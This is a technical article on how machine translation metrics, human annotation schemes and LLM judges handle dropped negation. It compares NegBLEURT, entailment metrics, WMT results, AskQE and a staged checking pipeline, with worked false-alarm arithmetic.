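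### NegBLEURT

Anschütz and colleagues trained a metric on negated sentences to make it more sensitive to negation. They collected pairs of English sentences in which the second contradicts the first. Most came from a set of Wikipedia claims and their refutations. They made another 2,110 pairs by running sentences from online reviews through a program that adds or removes verbal negation, turning "I have never been to Paris" into "I have been to Paris".

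A metric trained only on these pairs might learn to give every altered sentence a low score. So the team also had a language model paraphrase each original sentence, labelled the paraphrases 1 and the negated versions 0, and included every pair in both orders. This gave 68,780 pairs, half of them negated. They added about 9,300 human ratings from WMT and fine-tuned a very small version of BLEURT on the combined data to produce NegBLEURT.

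On DEMETR, negation lowered NegBLEURT's score by 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20. The two metrics use different scales, though. Dividing each fall by the fall for an unrelated translation makes the comparison fairer:

| Edit | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19% | 57% |
| Antonym | 11% | 23% |
| Name replaced | 25% | 23% |
| Noun removed | 17% | 6% |
| Gender changed | 12% | 1% |
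| Word misspelled | 7% | 17% |
| Words shuffled | 57% | 3% |

By this measure, NegBLEURT is about three times as sensitive to negation and twice as sensitive to antonyms. It is nearly insensitive to scrambled word order. The negation training probably didn't cause this, because the small BLEURT model the team started from also handled swapped words poorly.

The drawbacks of the training are clearer in a second model from the same study, because the results include its scores before training. The researchers fine-tuned MPNet, a general model for sentence embeddings, on the negation pairs alone. Negating a sentence then lowered the similarity score by 0.65, up from 0.14, but replacing a name lowered it by only 0.04, down from 0.12. The model's score for finding relevant documents on a standard benchmark also fell from 43.1 to 36.1, while its score for classifying texts rose from 65.1 to 70.8.

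NegBLEURT would not have helped with the rooms sentence. It was trained on English, so it can't be relied on for French output. It also needs a reference translation, which a developer doesn't have for new text. The program that made some of its training pairs handles only negated verbs, so it would not have produced a pair like "no more rooms" and "more rooms". A French version would need to be trained on French contradictions and paraphrases, including some with *ne ... plus*.

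### Metrics based on textual entailment

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking polarity, because "There are more rooms" contradicts "There are no more rooms" even though the two sentences share most of their words. A simple entailment metric runs a trained classifier on the reference and the translation in both directions, then subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment.

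Chen and Eger tested entailment metrics in *MENLI* (2023). These were much more robust than BERT-based metrics to deliberately misleading edits, but worse than the best translation metrics at ordinary scoring. Combining an entailment metric with an existing one improved both. That makes sense, since an entailment classifier is unlikely to penalise clumsy grammar or the wrong tone.

Running the classifier in both directions doubles the computation, which matters little for a small model. Training data is a bigger obstacle. XNLI, the multilingual entailment set that Amrhein and colleagues used for some of ACES, has only 7,500 sentence pairs, which people translated from English into 14 languages. To work without a reference, the classifier would also have to compare sentences in two languages. WMT now scores segments of several sentences, which may contain one reversed clause among many that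 agree.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

The table shows how closely metrics agreed with human scores in the last two WMT contests, with separate figures for ranking whole systems and for single segments. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues and the 2026 ones from the results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces. The segment measure changed between the two years, so only figures from the same year are comparable.

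| Metric | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025), Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

In the 2025 contest, prompted language models were the best at ranking systems but poor at scoring single segments, where simple reference-based metrics such as chrF did best. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and could not fully explain it. A control that received only the translation scored 0.494 on segments, slightly higher than GPT-4.1 or CometKiwi. Evidently, a metric could do about as well as those two on these segments without checking whether the translation meant the same as the source.

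By 2026, language models led on both measures, but prompting one did not guarantee a good result. A GEMBA variant that used the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.510 on segments, well below chrF. CometKiwi ranked second to GEMBA on DFKI's German negation pairs but last among the metrics that *Hy-MT3* lists. Overall agreement with human scores is therefore a poor guide to how well a metric handles negation, and vice versa.

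Neither year's main results score negation separately. Lavie and colleagues' summary of the 2025 challenge sets lists weaknesses such as gender bias and high scores for fluent but irrelevant text, but doesn't mention polarity. For 2026, WMT (2026) added a more relevant task, in which metrics must identify segments that have no errors and can be published without editing. A translation that reverses the source's meaning should fail that test, but the results combine this error with every other kind. WMT also invited new challenge sets and gave five earlier ones as examples, including ACES, but none of the five is devoted to negation.

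DFKI's 2024 figures seem to be the latest broad comparison of metrics on negation, and they don't cover newer metrics such as MetricX-25 or the models that led in 2026. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still cited reports that neural metrics misjudge polarity to explain why they didn't check it with COMET or CometKiwi.

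## Human annotators and language-model judges

Developers train most learned metrics on human ratings, so a metric's weak penalty for a dropped "not" may come from the raters. Most of these ratings today come from two annotation schemes, neither of which has a category for negation.

### What annotators mark

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators compare a translation with its source, mark the text containing each error, and assign the error a category and severity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses guidelines with 21 categories. A dropped "not" could count as an omission or a mistranslation. An error is major if it changes the meaning enough to confuse or mislead a reader, and minor if a reader would notice it but not be misled. A major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor one 1 and a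 punctuation error 0.1, so a lower total is better.

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The guidelines reserve 95 to 100 for perfect translations, 67 to 94 for those that keep the core meaning, 6 to 66 for those with major mistakes, and 0 to 5 for nonsense. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that annotators agreed with each other more than under MQM and worked 32 percent faster. Scores calculated from the marked errors alone were worse than the scores annotators assigned directly.

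A dropped negation is awkward to mark in either scheme because the translation has no wrong word to highlight. Two annotators who notice the same error may mark it differently, with one recording missing content and the other highlighting all of *il y a plus*.

### What one "not" costs

Suppose a hotel translates a ten-sentence notice that includes "The pool is not open to children." One translation is perfect except that it drops the "not", which costs 5 points under MQM. Another keeps the negation but has four awkward phrases, two slips of grammar and three misplaced commas:

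4 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 6.3

The notice that invites children into the pool therefore gets a better MQM score. It would have lost only 1 point if the annotator had treated the missing word as a minor error.

Six minor errors are not unusual in a passage of that length. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, where segments averaged roughly 100 words, Kocmi and colleagues report an average of 3.2 minor and 1.7 major errors per segment for English to Icelandic. Those annotators used ESA, but with MQM's weights the average would be 3.2 + 1.7 × 5 = 11.7 points. One extra dropped negation per hundred segments, counted as a major error, would raise a system's average by only 0.05 points.

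MQM works better on single sentences. The SFT model's *Puis il n'y a plus d'offres de chambres* would probably lose a point or two for its odd wording, and the BLEU-trained model's *Puis il y a plus de chambres* would probably lose at least five. MQM would then correctly rank the SFT model's translation higher, whereas BLEU ranked it lower.

ESA has no fixed penalty for an error, so an annotator who thinks the pool rule is important can give the notice a 20. Another annotator could reasonably decide that the notice keeps its core meaning, since the other nine sentences are correct, and give it an 80.

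### How far annotators agree

Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of human annotators, and between four language models and the humans. Each cell below contains two F1 scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The first is between humans, and the second is between humans and the best model for that row.

| Errors marked in overlapping places | MQM, WMT 2023 | MQM, web pages in 70 language pairs | ESA, WMT 2025 |
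|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.31 |
| Major errors | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.32 / 0.22 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Omissions | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.15 |

An F1 of 0.45 means that if two annotators mark the same number of major errors, fewer than half of one annotator's marks overlap with a major error marked by the other. Agreement is even lower for omissions, the category in which many dropped negations would be recorded. Annotators also disagreed on overall scores, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, in nearly all language pairs.

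These figures do not measure how often annotators miss a reversed meaning. Much of the disagreement is about where an error starts, how severe it is, or whether an awkward phrase is an error. A lost "not" is less subjective, so annotators who notice it should mostly agree that it is wrong. Noticing it may be harder. Annotators for English to Ukrainian spent an average of 0.3 seconds per source word, or 200 words a minute, including the time to read the translation and mark its errors. However, Kocmi and colleagues found that speed did not predict how well annotators agreed.

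High agreement can also be misleading. In 2025, the correlation between annotators' scores ranged from 0.17 for English-to-Maasai translation to 0.96 for English-to-Egyptian Arabic. Almaghout and colleagues explain the 0.96 by noting that about 60 percent of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and the annotators gave these zero, as instructed. They were agreeing about the language, which is a question of form. The four models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores.

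The models in this comparison were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning off or set low in the three open ones. Stronger judges would probably do better. Almaghout and colleagues also warn against replacing human annotators with a model just because it agrees with them more than they agree with each other, since one careless round of human annotation can produce that result.

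The choice of texts also affects whether annotators catch a dropped negation. To save effort in 2025, WMT had annotators rate only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most from one another, as measured by chrF. If every system translated a paragraph almost identically, but one dropped a "not", the chrF differences would be small and annotators might never see the paragraph.

### Readers who know only one language

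Annotators need to know both languages because a translation that drops a negation can still read fluently. A patient who reads "Take this medicine with food" in French cannot tell that the English said "Do not take this medicine with food", since both are ordinary instructions. A clumsy translation might make the patient ask a pharmacist, but the patient has no reason to question this one.

The person sending a translation can often read the source but not the translation. In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) give the example of an English speaker who must decide whether to share a French translation of a COVID-19 protocol. They point out that even rare errors in clinical instructions can put patients at serious risk.

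AskQE has a language model write questions that the English source answers. Google Translate turns the French back into English, and the model answers each question from the source and again from this back-translation. Different answers suggest that the translation changed something. The score is the average similarity between the paired answers. For the rooms sentence, a good question would be "Are any rooms available?", with the answer "No" from the source and "Yes" from the back-translation.

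In a controlled test, GPT-4o inserted errors into correct translations of COVID-19 texts in five languages. The word-overlap score between answers was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for errors that changed the meaning of a word or phrase, the lowest score among eight kinds of error. The method clearly responds to altered meaning, but the test did not separate negation from other alterations.

With real errors in biomedical translations, the scores were much closer together, at 0.736 for the mildest severity level and 0.688 for critical errors. Ki and colleagues also simulated accepting or rejecting each translation. AskQE matched the verdict based on human annotations in 75.75 percent of cases, against 68.85 percent for the best rival metric. However, a cruder rule that rejected a translation only after about five mismatched answers reached 74.19 percent. Since there were only 3.4 questions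 per text on average, that rule can hardly ever reject anything, so accepting nearly every translation would probably have scored about as well.

AskQE could miss a dropped negation in several ways. Only about 16 percent of its questions in the COVID-19 test asked whether something was true. If the answers are full sentences, such as "There are no more rooms available" and "There are more rooms available", their word-overlap score is 0.91 despite their opposite meanings. The back-translation can also hide the error, because *il y a plus de chambres* is ambiguous and Google Translate might turn it back into "there are no more rooms". Showing the sender the questions and both sets of answers would be safer than showing only an average score.

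### A general score or a question about polarity

LLM judges usually give each translation an overall score. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested this on English translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Three strong models scored each translation from 0 to 100 using only the source and the translation. In a sample of 3,000 weighted towards risky translations, the lowest-scoring tenth contained 81.6 percent of the major errors. Models of about the same strength as the translators found only 61.4 percent, so a judge should be stronger than the system it checks.

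The 81.6 percent figure is too favorable, because the same three models also decided which errors were major, this time with a human translation to help them. Metzger then labelled 500 of the 3,000 translations by hand, chosen to include many difficult cases. Of the 50 lowest-scoring translations in this set, 43 had a major error, which is a good result. They contained only 47.3 percent of the set's 91 major errors, but no method could have found more than 55 percent by selecting 50 translations.

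An overall score still mixes polarity with everything else. In *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026), a panel of three language models labelled 1,203 unusual translations from the same language and found 169 major errors, 18 of them in negation or polarity. On a test set where one of the researchers had found 15 major errors, the panel rated 10 of them major and the other five minor. The panel evidently detected a problem in each case but sometimes underrated its severity.

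Nguyen and colleagues showed their judge the source and a translation and asked only about the polarity of the main clause, so the judge didn't have to weigh a lost "not" against clumsy wording. In contrast, the general prompt GEMBA ranked German negation errors very well but did no better than guessing on Russian ones.

Asking only whether the main clause is negated would miss some errors. In "Guests who have not paid must leave", the main clause stays affirmative even if the translation drops the "not", so a checker would need to ask about every negated clause. A judge that sees the source might also assume that an ambiguous translation matches it. It would be safer to ask first about the translation alone. For *il y a plus de chambres*, which can mean "there are more rooms" or "there are no more rooms", the correct answer would then be "unclear".

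### How the automatic checks compared with people

Nguyen's team steered Gemma 3 4B to try to reverse the polarity of its translations, and asked three people to review the results. The reviewers decided whether each steered translation was a clean flip, meaning it reversed the polarity of the model's ordinary translation and changed nothing else. For short sentences, the team compared the reviewers' decisions with the results of marker rules, which look for negation cues. For longer sentences, it compared them with the LLM judge's decisions.

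| | Marker rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Translations reviewed | 800 | 1,728 |
| Agreement with people | 96.5% | 93.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.732 | 0.612 |
| False positives (only the automatic check called it a clean flip) | 1 | 106 |
| False negatives (only the person called it a clean flip) | 27 | 3 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

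People labeled about 88 percent of the longer translations as clean flips, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with them that often. This is why 93.7 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.612.

The published precision and recall imply that people rejected about 200 of the 1,728 translations, and the judge accepted 106 of these, or roughly half. A person could reject a translation because its content had drifted, even if its polarity had flipped. The 106 false positives therefore cannot all be counted as mistakes about polarity, and they do not give a false-alarm rate for a polarity check.

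More encouragingly, the judge missed only three of the roughly 1,520 clean flips that people confirmed. However, it compared the ordinary and steered translations side by side, which makes a missing "not" easier to spot. A developer looking for accidental flips usually has only one translation of each sentence, and nearly all of those translations are correct. The human review did not test the judge in that situation.

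The same judge examined single translations when it checked the unsteered models. Even if every problem it reported there was a false alarm, it passed at least 93 percent of the sound translations, though the figure could be lower on ordinary text.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model translates 10,000 negated sentences and drops the negation in 1 percent of them. A judge with 95 percent sensitivity (the share of these errors it catches) and 95 percent specificity (the share of correct translations it passes) would catch 95 of the 100 errors, but it would also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 correct translations. Only 95 of the 590 translations it flagged, or 16 percent, would contain a dropped negation.

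In general, with flip rate r, sensitivity s and specificity c,

share of alarms that are real = s·r / (s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r))

With sensitivity held at 95 percent, the result depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Flip rate | Real alarms at 95% specificity | Real alarms at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 16% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% |

A developer who counted every alarm as a flip would report an error rate of 5.9 percent instead of the true rate of 1 percent. The developer could also fail to notice if fine-tuning doubled the flips from 100 to 200, because the alarms would rise only from 590 to 680.

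It is possible to correct the count for known error rates:

r = (alarm rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.01, the true rate. But if the developer believed the specificity was 94 percent instead of 95, the estimate would be slightly below zero, so when flips are this rare, someone has to read the flagged translations.

### An order of checks

The easiest step is to find the source sentences that contain a negation. A list of negation words works reasonably well for English, though it misses verbs such as "fail" and "lack". Keeping some affirmative sentences also helps, because a model can add a negation that isn't in the source.

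Marker rules can then sort the translations. A translation without a negation cue is suspicious, but it may still be correct, as when "not satisfied" becomes "dissatisfied". A French rule must not count *plus* on its own as a negation cue, or the reversed rooms sentence would pass. It should count *pas* even without *ne*.

An LLM judge can examine the suspicious translations with a question about polarity. If the rules and the judge both have 95 percent sensitivity and specificity and make their mistakes independently, the 10,000 sentences reduce as follows:

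| | Flipped | Correct | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negated sentences | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the rules | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Flagged by the rules and the judge | 90 | 25 | 78% |

Bilingual annotators would then read about 115 translations instead of 590. The independence assumption is fairly reasonable for false alarms, since a judge prompted to count prefixes as negation should clear most cases like "dissatisfied". It is riskier for missed flips, because if a sentence has two negations and the translation loses one, the remaining cue satisfies the rules and the translation is never sent to the judge. Sentences with several cues should therefore go to the judge whatever the rules find.

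The annotators, ideally two per sentence, should answer the same narrow question about polarity instead of doing a full MQM annotation. They should also read a random sample of the translations that passed, mixed with the flagged ones so that they do not know which are which. In the example, 10 flips remain among nearly 9,900 passed translations, so a sample of 500 would probably contain none. If the checks were missing half of all flips, the same sample would have about a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. Adding some translations with deliberately reversed polarity would test both the checks and the annotators more directly, since annotators can also overlook a missing "not".
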